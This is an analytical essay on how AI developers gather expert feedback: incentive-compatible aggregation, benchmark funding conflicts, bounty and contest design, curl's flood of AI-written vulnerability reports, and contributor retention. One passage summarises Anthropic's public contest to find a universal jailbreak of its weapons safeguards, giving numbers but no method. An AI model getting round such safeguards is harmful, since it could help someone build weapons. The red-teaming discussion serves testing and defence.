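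This assumes that the model can adjust every feature separately. If so, the result for each feature depends only on whether the median labeller wants more or less of it. Someone who wants more brevity gains nothing by exaggerating, because either the median labeller already wants more too or the exaggeration doesn't change the median. Lying may still bring a small gain because the method estimates preferences from a limited number of comparisons. The proven limit on that gain halves when each labeller supplies four times as many comparisons.

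Real features are often correlated. For example, a shorter answer is usually less thorough. The method can also reduce quality when everyone is honest. One part of the proven upper limit on this loss shrinks as more labellers join, but another part grows. If the number of labellers doubles, each must supply about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. These are worst-case limits, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

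A more basic problem with the median is that it ignores how strongly a minority feels. Suppose seven of ten cardiologists would slightly prefer to leave out a warning about kidney disease (a value of −1 each), and three think it is very important (+10 each). The mean is +2.3, so the model should include the warning, but the median is −1. In their proof, Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the median of a large group as close to its mean, which is true only if opinions are spread fairly evenly around the mean. Asking 1,000 cardiologists with the same split of opinion would produce the same mean and median.

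### When competitors train a model together

Companies can also have a reason to mislead each other. Hospital groups, for example, might train a shared model without showing each other their patients' records. Each would compute an update from its own data and send it to a central server, which would average the updates. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) study what happens when each participant wants a good model for itself and bad ones for its competitors.

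Suppose five hospital groups pool their figures on how long patients stay after a heart operation. All five find an average of 10 days, but one reports 15, so the shared average is 11. That group knows what it added and can correct the result to 10, while its competitors plan for 11. Dorner and colleagues prove that if there is no penalty and no limit on how far a report can be from the truth, somebody always gains by distorting more. In practice there are limits, since nobody would believe a report of 500 days, and with such limits sharing can still be useful.

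Their solution is to charge each participant in proportion to the squared distance between its report and the average, and to divide each charge among the other participants. At $10,000 per squared day, the dishonest group is 4 days from the average and pays $160,000. Each of the other four is 1 day away and pays $10,000. After the charges are shared out, the dishonest group has lost $150,000 and each of the others has gained $37,500. If misleading its competitors by a day was worth $100,000 to the group, it would have done better to be honest. When everyone is honest, the payments cancel out on average.

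The calculation would be the same for an honest hospital group that treats sicker patients and really has an average stay of 15 days. The method assumes that all participants draw their data from the same population and can't predict that theirs will be unusual. It also assumes that they value the payments on the same scale as the harm to competitors, and the proof does not cover groups that collude. Dorner and colleagues warn that honest participants with unusual data may face large charges or decline to take part, and they recommend the method for companies rather than individuals. A developer should not use it on cardiologists, because it would fine a cardiologist for being the only one to notice the drug interaction.

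They also propose a version without money, in which the server sends a less accurate result to anyone whose report looks suspicious. They later corrected the proof for this version. The version fails if a participant can ignore the shared result and rely entirely on its own data, because that participant could ruin everyone else's estimate without losing anything.

In simulations with handwriting samples and tweets, participants profited most by adding almost no distortion when the penalty was large enough. Replacing the mean with a median helped at first, but participants could do as much damage as before by adding more distortion. The simulated participants followed a script, so the experiments don't test how real companies would respond.

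### When the developer pays for the test

A developer that pays for a test of its own models has a stake in the result. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI funded the benchmark, but the public learned this only that December, when the company announced a record score for its o3 model.

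Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore test early versions of a model as often as it liked and keep the changes that raised the score, which would give it an advantage over its competitors even if it never trained on the problems. Epoch AI staff said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally.

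Many of the mathematicians did not know any of this. They had signed confidentiality agreements to keep the problems from leaking, so they had some reason to think AI companies would not see the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's role publicly, but acknowledged that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them, though not systematically. Mathematicians who wanted to help the public measure AI, but not to help OpenAI improve it, could not make that choice if they did not know of OpenAI's role.

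Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information. It also prepared 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. These problems allow a fairer test, but the sample is small. A model that scores 25% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so the test could reveal a large unfair advantage but not a modest one.

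Funding from other sources can make a benchmark less dependent on one developer. Epoch AI's *Support us*, a public list of large donations, includes $70,000 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. But a list of donations may not include payments for commissioned work, so contributors should still ask who will own their problems and who will see the solutions.

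An expert whom a developer pays to judge its model has a similar conflict, because she could lose the next contract if her verdict is harsh. The developer can reduce this pressure by committing to several projects in advance and letting an outside body choose the experts.

### Safeguards and their costs

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. Before assigning any work, the developer can ask experts about their employers, shares, patents, recent funding and published positions on the question. Some will find this intrusive, so the developer could keep the details private and publish only a summary, such as that two of the five reviewers work for competitors. Disclosure doesn't correct a biased score, so the developer also has to use the information when deciding who judges what.

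It can also hide whether a person or an AI wrote an answer, and which company's AI it was. The evidence on whether such labels matter is mixed. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labelling a short story AI-written did not change its average ratings in an experiment with 254 people. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), however, people judging literary style were less likely to choose a passage labelled AI-written.

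The bias was even larger in AI judges, so they are not a neutral replacement for experts with a stake. Thirteen AI models chose the AI-written passage 30% of the time when the labels were correct, and 64% when it was labelled as human-written. Neither study tested professionals whose own jobs were at risk. Hiding the labels takes very little effort, so it is still worth doing, although even without them a specialist may recognise a competitor's method or a chatbot's style.

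Assigning answers at random prevents experts from choosing whose work they judge. But it also matches experts to subjects less well, and the economists who commented on Wikipedia wrote longer and better comments when the subject matched their expertise. A developer could compromise by choosing at random among specialists who know the subject and have no direct interest in the product.

When everyone who understands a question has taken a side, a mixed panel is better than a single judge. A developer deciding how a chatbot should compare surgery with drugs could ask two surgeons, two cardiologists who prefer drugs, and a family doctor who refers patients to both. Their biases will cancel out only if the two sides are about equally biased. If each expert charges $200 an hour, an hour's discussion costs $1,000 instead of the $200 for a single judge, so the developer should save panels for disputed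 questions that affect many answers.

A median or a cap on each person's influence is useful for routine ratings, as long as someone reads the outliers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also suggests collecting more than a choice between two answers, for example by allowing a third option. An expert with no preference could then say so instead of picking an answer at random. This requires more work from the experts and a more complicated way of combining their answers.

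The developer can also publish reviewers' disagreements. "Median 7, but one reviewer gave 0 because of a possible drug interaction" is far more useful to a hospital than "7". Reviewers should also be less likely to shade their scores if colleagues will read their reasons. But writing reasons takes time, competitors may quote the harshest one in their advertising, and readers in a small field may guess who wrote it.

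Excluding every expert with an interest in the answer could leave nobody competent. Suppose 40 cardiologists in a country treat a rare heart-rhythm disorder. If 25 have advised companies that make products for it, and another 10 work for hospitals choosing between those products, only five remain. Companies may not have asked those five for advice because the five have the least experience. All 40 could also lose work to a good enough AI, so a strict rule would exclude the five as well and leave only retired specialists and doctors from other fields.

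A more practical rule would depend on whether other people can check the feedback. A competitor's employee has a good reason to search hard for faults, and another cardiologist can confirm a wrong dose whoever reported it. The developer can therefore accept fault reports from all 40, provided they disclose their interests. For a judgement that is hard to check, such as which of two reasonable treatments the chatbot should mention first, the developer could let the five decide after reading signed comments from the other 35.

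## Getting outside experts to test models and report flaws

A developer willing to hear from all 40 heart-rhythm specialists still has to decide how to ask them. It could set up a panel, paying ten of them to test its chatbot for a week; hold a contest, with a prize for the worst fault anyone finds by Friday; or offer a bounty, promising money to whoever reports a fault at any time.

### Panels, contests and bounties

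Members of a panel earn a fee for their time, whatever they find. The developer picks them, gives each a different part to test and has them sign confidentiality agreements, so little work overlaps and little leaks. But the developer gets ideas only from the people it thought to invite. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release was close to this arrangement.

A contest attracts strangers, who may try things that no invited expert would. They all attack the same target until a fixed date, so they duplicate much of each other's work, and most of them earn nothing. A bounty stays open all year, which suits someone like a doctor who happens to find a flaw. But the developer can't predict how many reports will arrive or who will send them.

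Anthropic has used both an invited group and a public contest to test its safeguards against questions about weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model past its safeguards on a whole list of forbidden questions. The 183 people in the invited group spent about 3,000 hours over two months, with up to $15,000 on offer, and none of them found one. In the public contest, in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in a week. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Those four shared all of the prize money, $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing by all participants. The contest used a later version of the safeguards, so it may have succeeded because of that version rather than because it was open to the public.

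The table gives the terms that three companies announced for four later programmes. Such terms change often, so the dates matter.

| Programme | Who could take part | Top payment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards bounty, May 2025 | invited researchers and accepted applicants | $25,000 |
| OpenAI's biology bounty, July 2025 | vetted applicants | $25,000 |
| OpenAI's contest on an open model, August 2025 | anyone | a share of $500,000 |
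| Google's AI bounty, October 2025 | anyone | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

OpenAI required testers in its biology bounty to keep their questions, the model's answers and their findings confidential. For its contest, it planned to publish a data set based on the winning entries. Publishing was reasonable in the contest because anyone could already download the model, but a published way around biological safeguards could help someone make a weapon.

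None of the four programs would have paid a cardiologist for finding a wrong drug dose. The two bounties on safeguards covered only a few extreme dangers, OpenAI's contest covered behaviour such as deception, and Google excluded problems with model outputs and asked users to report those through the product. An expert whose field isn't weapons or computer security can often report a flaw only through a feedback button.

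### How many testers to let in

Economists long advised keeping contests small, and in some of their models the ideal number of competitors is two. Each extra competitor lowers everyone's chance of winning, so everyone tries less hard. But adding competitors also makes it more likely that one of them will have an unusually good idea.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects at TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Programmers competed in online rooms of up to 20 people and had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Everyone got the same problems, but some rooms were smaller than others, largely by chance, because some people who signed up didn't appear. The researchers compared 9,661 of these small contests, covering 645 problems. Nearly all the contests had between 15 and 20 competitors.

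| Effect of one more competitor, in points | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems from one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems that combine several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283, so going from 15 competitors to 20 lowered it by roughly 8%. The best score hardly changed overall (−0.9, which could easily be chance). The best score fell on problems from one field, such as simple mathematics, where good programmers know the standard method and an extra attempt adds little. On problems that combined fields, nobody knew in advance which approach would work, and more attempts made up for the lost effort.

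The rise of 2.2 could also be due to chance, by a rough calculation from the published margins of error. The difference between the two kinds of problem is more certain. The safest reading is that extra competitors hurt the best result on routine problems and do little harm on uncertain ones. Average scores fell about as much in contests without prize money, so a ranking alone can discourage people too.

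Checking a chatbot's doses for 200 common drugs is routine, so a developer should divide the list among a few pharmacists. Searching for unforeseen ways that an AI agent could mishandle a hospital's appointments is more like the problems that combine fields, and it would justify admitting many testers. The developer could still copy TopCoder and split 200 testers into ten groups with a prize in each, so that each tester competes against 19 others instead of 199. The developer also has to judge every entry, which is another reason to limit entry when the work is routine.

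### Whether testers should see each other's findings

Testers who compete for a prize have a reason to keep their findings to themselves. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested what happens when a contest makes people share. They randomly divided 733 TopCoder members into three groups and gave each group two weeks to write a program that compares and labels genetic sequences, a task from Harvard Medical School.

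Participants in the secret group couldn't see each other's work, while those in the open group could read each submission as soon as it arrived. The third group worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second. Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. In the open group, half the money went to the best programs and half to the people whose earlier work the winners had used.

| | Secret | Secret, then open | Open |
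|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing was associated with less work. Participants in the open group averaged 3.0 submissions each, compared with 6.9 in the secret group. (The paper gives 3.9 for the open group, but 99 submissions from 33 people is 3.0.) They also reported working 10 hours instead of 14. Fewer people entered the open group, though by a standard calculation, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

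The open group still produced the best program. Thirty of its 33 participants read other people's submissions, about 34 each, and the group soon converged on the approaches that scored well. Each version of the contest ran only once, so one brilliant early submission could have improved the work of everyone who read it. Sharing could just as easily have led the whole group to a mediocre method. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that sharing may not produce better results elsewhere.

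When testing AI models, the number of approaches may matter more than the best score. A developer that wants a safe chatbot needs to know about every serious fault, whereas one that wants a single fast program can ignore the other 98 submissions. That favours secrecy while testers are first exploring. Sharing is more useful later, when they need to learn how far a known fault extends and whether a fix works.

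The third group's rules are therefore a good starting point. Testers could work alone for a week and collect their prizes, then spend a second week reading each other's findings and looking for related faults. If the first week's prizes are settled before anyone shares, nobody loses by having reported early. Part of the second week's prize money should go to testers whose findings led others to new ones. Faults that could help someone cause serious harm need tighter rules. The developer may want to share only the general topic of those faults, and only with testers it has vetted.

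### What happens when only the first report earns money

Many bounties pay only for the first report of a fault, which creates a race. Suppose a developer offers $10,000 for a particular fault. Each tester spends five hours looking, worth $500 of their time, and has a 20% chance of finding it. Everyone who finds it is equally likely to be first. With n testers, the expected payment to each is

$10,000 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / n

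The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finds the fault.

| Testers | Chance that someone finds it | Expected payment to each | After $500 of time | Expected duplicate reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | $1,345 | +$845 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 89% | $893 | +$393 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 99% | $494 | −$6 | 3.0 |
| 50 | almost 100% | $200 | −$300 | 9.0 |

With five testers, each can expect a good profit. With 20, they roughly break even, and with 50, they lose an average of $300 each. The 30 testers added between 20 and 50 barely raise the chance of finding the fault, but they use $15,000 worth of time and send the developer six more duplicate reports. This is the reverse of the volunteer's dilemma, in which too few people do the job.

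The race also drives out the people the developer most wants. If a cardiologist's time is worth $200 an hour, her five hours cost $1,000, and looking is worthwhile only if there are at most eight testers, including her. A student whose time is worth $20 an hour breaks even with 100 testers. Real testers don't know how many others are looking, so an expert who has lost two races may assume there are too many and stop looking.

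Doubling the bounty to $20,000 would let about 40 testers break even instead of 20, but the extra money would mostly buy duplicate reports. The developer could instead let a tester reserve one area, such as advice on heart failure, for a week and pay only that person for faults found there. It could also pay something to everyone who independently reports the same fault within a few days. That reduces the risk for each tester, but friends could pass a finding around and all claim it, so the payment for a duplicate should be small.

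AI assistants make the race much worse. If software can do the same search for $20, about 500 people can enter before the expected payment falls below their costs. On average, 100 of them would report the fault, and someone would have to read 99 duplicates.

### The risks of testing without an invitation

Experts who test a model uninvited work unpaid and also risk losing their accounts. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and an automatic filter may flag a toxicologist who asks a chatbot about 50 lethal doses as a possible poisoner. If the company closes her account, her study ends, and she may lose a tool she uses for other work.

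The company could also sue her. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people with computer crimes for good-faith security research. But that policy does not stop companies from suing, and a study of a model's biased or medically wrong answers may not count as security research.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith and within stated rules. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

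The second promise is harder to keep, because a company can't tell from someone's questions whether they are a toxicologist or a poisoner, and anyone caught misusing a model could claim to have been doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other outside bodies could vouch for researchers beforehand, and that suspended researchers should be able to appeal. Vouching in advance would make false claims much harder, but it favours people with university backing.

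*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many of the same researchers, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each developer that accept reports of more than security problems and protect the people who submit them, and a shared centre that would pass reports on to every company affected. Models from different companies often have the same flaws, so a report to only one company leaves the users of the others exposed.

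A shared centre is hard to combine with bounties that reward the first person to report a flaw. A tester who finds a flaw in five companies' models could collect five bounties by approaching each company separately, but perhaps only one if the centre told them all at once. To offset this, the companies would have to agree to split a single, larger payment. They would also have to limit confidentiality agreements like the one in OpenAI's biology bounty, for example by letting testers inform the centre immediately and the public after 90 days.

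Outside testers now have some protection. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators of their riskiest models, either by taking legal action or by cutting off access. Evaluators must meet conditions, such as leaving users' private data alone and following the company's timetable for publication. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The promise helps evaluators whom a company has already accepted more than it helps a doctor who starts testing on her own. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing, but it protects testers only from companies that adopt it.

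Before starting a large test, the toxicologist should ask the developer for written permission that names her account, the topics she will cover and the date after which she may publish. If the developer doesn't reply, she has some reason to expect little protection.

### How curl ran out of people to check reports

A developer that protects testers and pays them well may get more reports than it can read. This has happened to curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations. A small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, maintains it.

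The curl project had run a bug bounty since 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 real vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. By 2025, fewer than one report in 20 described a real vulnerability. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI-written report that cited a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. At that average payment, a report with a one-in-50 chance of success was worth about $23 to its sender, who might have spent five minutes on it. In January 2026, Stenberg announced that the bounty would end that month.

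At first this seemed to work. By late February the flow of reports had fallen substantially, according to Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026). But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which Stenberg thought might be part of the reason. GitHub's system lacked basic features, such as private notes between team members, so curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying for reports.

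The reports then came back, and Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the April rate at about twice that of 2025. This time the reports were good. Some 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI, and many others described ordinary bugs. Almost all the reporters had used AI, and some sent nearly identical reports of the same flaw because they used the same tools.

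The bounty ended at about the same time as better AI models arrived, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the money. But reports came back after the bounty ended, which shows that money wasn't necessary to attract them. Once software does most of the searching, credit for finding a flaw in famous code may be a sufficient reward.

Accurate reports are harder to deal with than invented ones. Each takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, explains that the curl team can't skip them because a vulnerability found by AI is as dangerous to users as any other.

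In July 2026 the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with paid support contracts. No new customers signed up to get around the pause, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The team also feared a flood of reports in August, but only seven arrived in the first week, including one confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* (2026). Reporters may have lost interest or turned to other projects, which would suggest that many weren't strongly committed to helping curl. Some of the flaws they found in July may also have gone unreported.

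The relief was brief, and in one week in October curl received about ten reports a day. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, and keeps only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, expects this to let outsiders help assess reports and check fixes. Public reporting also gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Over 90% of recent reports fell below the serious levels, so most of the work can now be done in public.

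AI developers could make the same division. A chatbot's habit of inventing legal citations could go on a public list, where lawyers can confirm it and later reporters can see that someone has already found it. A failure of the chatbot's safeguards against weapons questions should stay private. Developers could just as easily copy two of curl's other rules. Its disclosure policy asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting a long AI-written account, and the project accepts no more than two open code changes from one contributor at a time.

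### Flaws that AI finds faster than people can fix them

Curl's maintainers had also asked for more reports. In October they joined a free service from Anthropic that scans open-source software for vulnerabilities. On November 5 they received an automated e-mail listing 45 at once, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Findings |
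|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 identified real problems, but no user had run into most of them. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. A maintainer who trusted the scanner's good record and applied that change without checking it would have made curl less safe. If each report took four hours to assess, the team spent 180 hours confirming five minor vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that the project might leave the service if the findings stayed this trivial.

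The same shortage of checkers appears on a much larger scale in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared the ledger with its state two months earlier, which Garrity (2026) had described in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the November figure for reports waiting with maintainers.

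| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

Maintainers had fixed 217 flaws, about 4% of the roughly 5,100 that had reached them and were still valid. Those fixes are only 0.6% of all the flaws found, but most of the others had never been reported to maintainers. The first queue is at Anthropic, which wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand. The second queue, at the software projects, grew by 2,770 reports in two months, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

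The ledger probably understates how much maintainers have done. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The ledger can also be out of date, since it was not updated from May until about the start of September. Curl's results came too late for the November count, but it had dealt with 30 of its 41 genuine problems within two weeks. Even so, a backlog of nearly 5,000 reports is too large to be explained by late record-keeping alone. *Glasswing* considers part of VulnCheck's criticism justified and part a misreading of the figures. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so neither is a neutral judge of how useful the findings are.

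Anthropic pays for these scans, but volunteers spend hours checking the findings. Anthropic could reduce that work by sending each project its five most serious findings first, then sending more only when the maintainers ask. It could also pay experienced programmers to check findings and write the fixes, since most of the fixes for curl still took human work.

A developer that opens a bounty on its own model should budget for checking reports in the same way. In the example with AI-assisted testers, a $10,000 bounty drew 100 reports of one fault. Even at one hour per report, paying an expert $100 an hour to check them would cost the developer another $10,000. Requiring every report to include the exact conversation that shows the fault would save some of that time. If the developer can check only 20 reports a week, it should pay a small panel to test the model and open the bounty once it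 has hired more people to check reports.

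## Keeping experienced contributors from leaving

People who check flaw reports or write rubrics build skill with practice, and a developer loses that skill whenever one of them leaves. The size of the loss depends on who leaves, because a small minority usually does most of the work.

### How unequal contribution is

Zooniverse is a website where volunteers help scientists with jobs such as classifying galaxies and transcribing old ships' logbooks. Sauermann and Franzoni's *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* covers 180 days of each of the seven projects that began there in 2010. About 100,000 people took part. On average, 73% of a project's volunteers never came back after their first day. They did 15% of the work, while the most active tenth of volunteers did 79%.

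Contributions are similarly concentrated in other volunteer projects. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone does the same amount and a figure near 1 meaning that one person does almost everything. Zooniverse's projects averaged 0.85. Sauermann and Franzoni cite figures of 0.75 to 0.79 for open-source software and at least 0.92 for Wikipedia.

The top tenth also worked about 14% faster than everyone else. They typically had no such lead on their first day, so practice probably explains it better than talent does. But even regular volunteers, those active on at least seven days, came back less often over time, with the average break between visits growing from about five days to eight. A developer can watch for lengthening breaks and contact experts before they stop altogether.

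*Quantifying online citizen science* found that only 0.9% of Zooniverse's 2.3 million accounts were active in June 2021. On eBird, where birdwatchers record their sightings, the figure was 49%. The two sites may count accounts differently, but many birdwatchers also like to keep a record of what they have seen, which gives them a personal reason to return.

Paid platforms have more to gain from keeping newcomers than the volunteer projects that supply most of the evidence on retention. A platform that has interviewed a cardiologist, checked her licence and trained her to write rubrics loses money if she leaves after her first rubric, whereas Zooniverse spends almost nothing on someone who classifies three galaxies and leaves.

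### Software that depends on one or two people

Programmers use the term "truck factor" for the number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before a project stalled. In 2016, Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular GitHub projects and found that it was one or two for 65% of them. They worked from records of who wrote which files, so they may have missed people who understood the code but hadn't written it. In a later study of 1,932 popular projects, they found that 16% had at some point lost all of their key developers. Only 41% of those projects found replacements and survived.

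Many experienced contributors leave for reasons that have little to do with the project. When Miller and colleagues surveyed 151 people who had stopped contributing to open-source software, the most common reasons concerned their jobs, such as a new employer that didn't support the work. Awards and thank-you messages would not have kept the people who left for these reasons, but a project can still make it easy for them to hand over what they know and to come back later.

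Exhaustion is more dangerous because an exhausted expert may hand over to the wrong person. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include, largely alone and without pay. In 2022, Collin told impatient users about long-term mental health problems and later shared control with a helpful newcomer. Two years later, an engineer discovered that the newcomer had hidden a back door in the program. An AI developer that relies on one toxicologist should train a second while the first still has the time and energy to judge whether the second is any good.

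### How Wikipedia lost good newcomers

English Wikipedia had 56,400 active editors in March 2007, and then the number began to fall. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) asked whether newcomers had become worse or the site had become less welcoming. They and several Wikipedia volunteers read the first edits of about 100 newcomers from each half-year, without seeing the dates, and judged whether each person was trying to help.

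The share of newcomers who were well-meaning stayed at around 80% after early 2006, but other editors became more likely to undo their work. In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of well-meaning newcomers had at least one early edit completely undone by other editors. A year later, 18.2% did. Over the same period, the share of well-meaning newcomers who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

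Wikipedia responded to vandalism and rapid growth by tightening its rules and automating much of its quality control. Some programs rejected edits automatically. Others, such as Huggle, showed an experienced editor a stream of suspicious changes to accept or reject with one click. When newcomers asked on an article's discussion page why someone had rejected their work, Huggle users replied 7% of the time, compared with 53% for editors who used Twinkle, a slower tool built into the browser.

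Well-meaning newcomers whose edits were undone had about 40% lower odds of staying than similar newcomers whose edits were not. Rejection through a tool lowered the odds much further, but the margin of error runs from almost no extra effect to almost complete loss. In a larger sample of 100,000 newcomers, rejection through a tool roughly halved the odds compared with rejection without one. That estimate is more precise, but the sample includes vandals, who are more likely to be rejected through a tool and less likely to stay anyway.

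Rejected early edits can't explain most of the decline, though. If every well-meaning newcomer whose early edits were rejected had left, and the rest had stayed at the same rate as before, the rise in rejections from 6.1% to 18.2% would have cut the share who stayed from 25.6% to about 22.3%. That is less than a quarter of the actual fall. Later rejections, deleted articles and a growing body of rules may account for some of the rest. Newer editors also found it harder to change those rules.

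Wikipedia could also have been following a normal life cycle. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, describes how very different online communities grow, peak and decline at different dates, which makes a single outside cause such as Facebook less likely. Another theory is that editors had finished the easy articles. Halfaker and colleagues reply that fewer than 0.4% of articles were rated "good", so plenty of work remained. But improving a weak article on tax law is much harder than starting one on a famous footballer, so newcomers may still have found less they could do.

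Platforms that screen experts automatically could repeat Wikipedia's mistake without noticing, because they never see the work of the good people they turn away. Suppose an AI interviewer rejects 300 applicants a month. The platform could pick 50 at random and ask a specialist to reassess them. If the specialist would have accepted 20, the platform is probably losing about 120 good experts a month, and almost certainly more than 70.

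The same applies to a new expert's first few rubrics. Software can return a rubric that has no point values, but a person should explain any rejection that depends on medical judgement. The expert should be able to reply, and to fix the rubric rather than lose it. Checking work before it goes live isn't necessarily harmful. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 17 language editions of Wikipedia, which found that such checks had only a moderate effect on participation.

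### What AI has done to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

AI can also drive people away from a project by making their help seem unnecessary. The clearest decline is at Stack Overflow, where new questions have almost stopped, although the site's troubles began before ChatGPT.

To isolate ChatGPT's effect, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) cites their 2023 estimate that ChatGPT reduced posting by 16%. The estimate covers only ChatGPT's first months, when the model was much weaker than today's, so the effect is probably much larger now.

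The evidence on Wikipedia is more mixed. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 write versions of about 2,200 popular articles that people had created since 2020. They compared the half that most resembled the model's versions with the other half, over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's launch. In their first six months, the similar articles lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the dissimilar ones. They also lost about seven edits a month, but chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

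Activity on the similar articles had hardly changed, so the gap came from the dissimilar ones gaining readers and edits. GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021, so many of the dissimilar articles were probably about later events, and a busy year for news could have produced some of the gap.

In *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), researchers at King's College London studied Wikipedia in twelve languages, six spoken mainly where ChatGPT was available and six spoken mainly where it was not. They found little sign of any effect on edits or editor numbers. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) reports that readership had not fallen overall, though it had grown more slowly where people could use ChatGPT. These results are compatible with Lyu and colleagues' findings, because totals for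 a whole language can hide losses on particular subjects.

A newer study from the same university covers English Wikipedia up to July 2025. Reeves and colleagues found that edits to pages about Wikipedia's policies fell by 22–25% relative to article edits just after ChatGPT's launch, with no lasting change in the trend afterwards. Because they compared these pages with articles, they could not detect a decline that affected both equally.

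AI search summaries are a newer threat to readership, since people can get Wikipedia's facts without visiting it. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared search traffic to English articles with traffic to the German or French versions of the same articles as Google introduced its summaries in different places at different times. The English articles lost substantial traffic relative to the other versions. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that the University of Washington put the loss in visits from search engines at an estimated 5%, a measure that Google disputes.

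The next table gives the most recent counts. Two come from Reeves and colleagues, and three come from *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay by a former chair of the foundation that runs Wikipedia. The foundation's figure for human readers comes from Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*.

| What people did | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
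| Viewed pages, all Wikimedia sites | 2016 to 2025 | −9% | Henner |
| Registered new accounts, all Wikimedia sites | 2016 to 2025 | −36% | Henner |
| Made edits, all Wikimedia sites | 2016 to 2025 | +37% | Henner |
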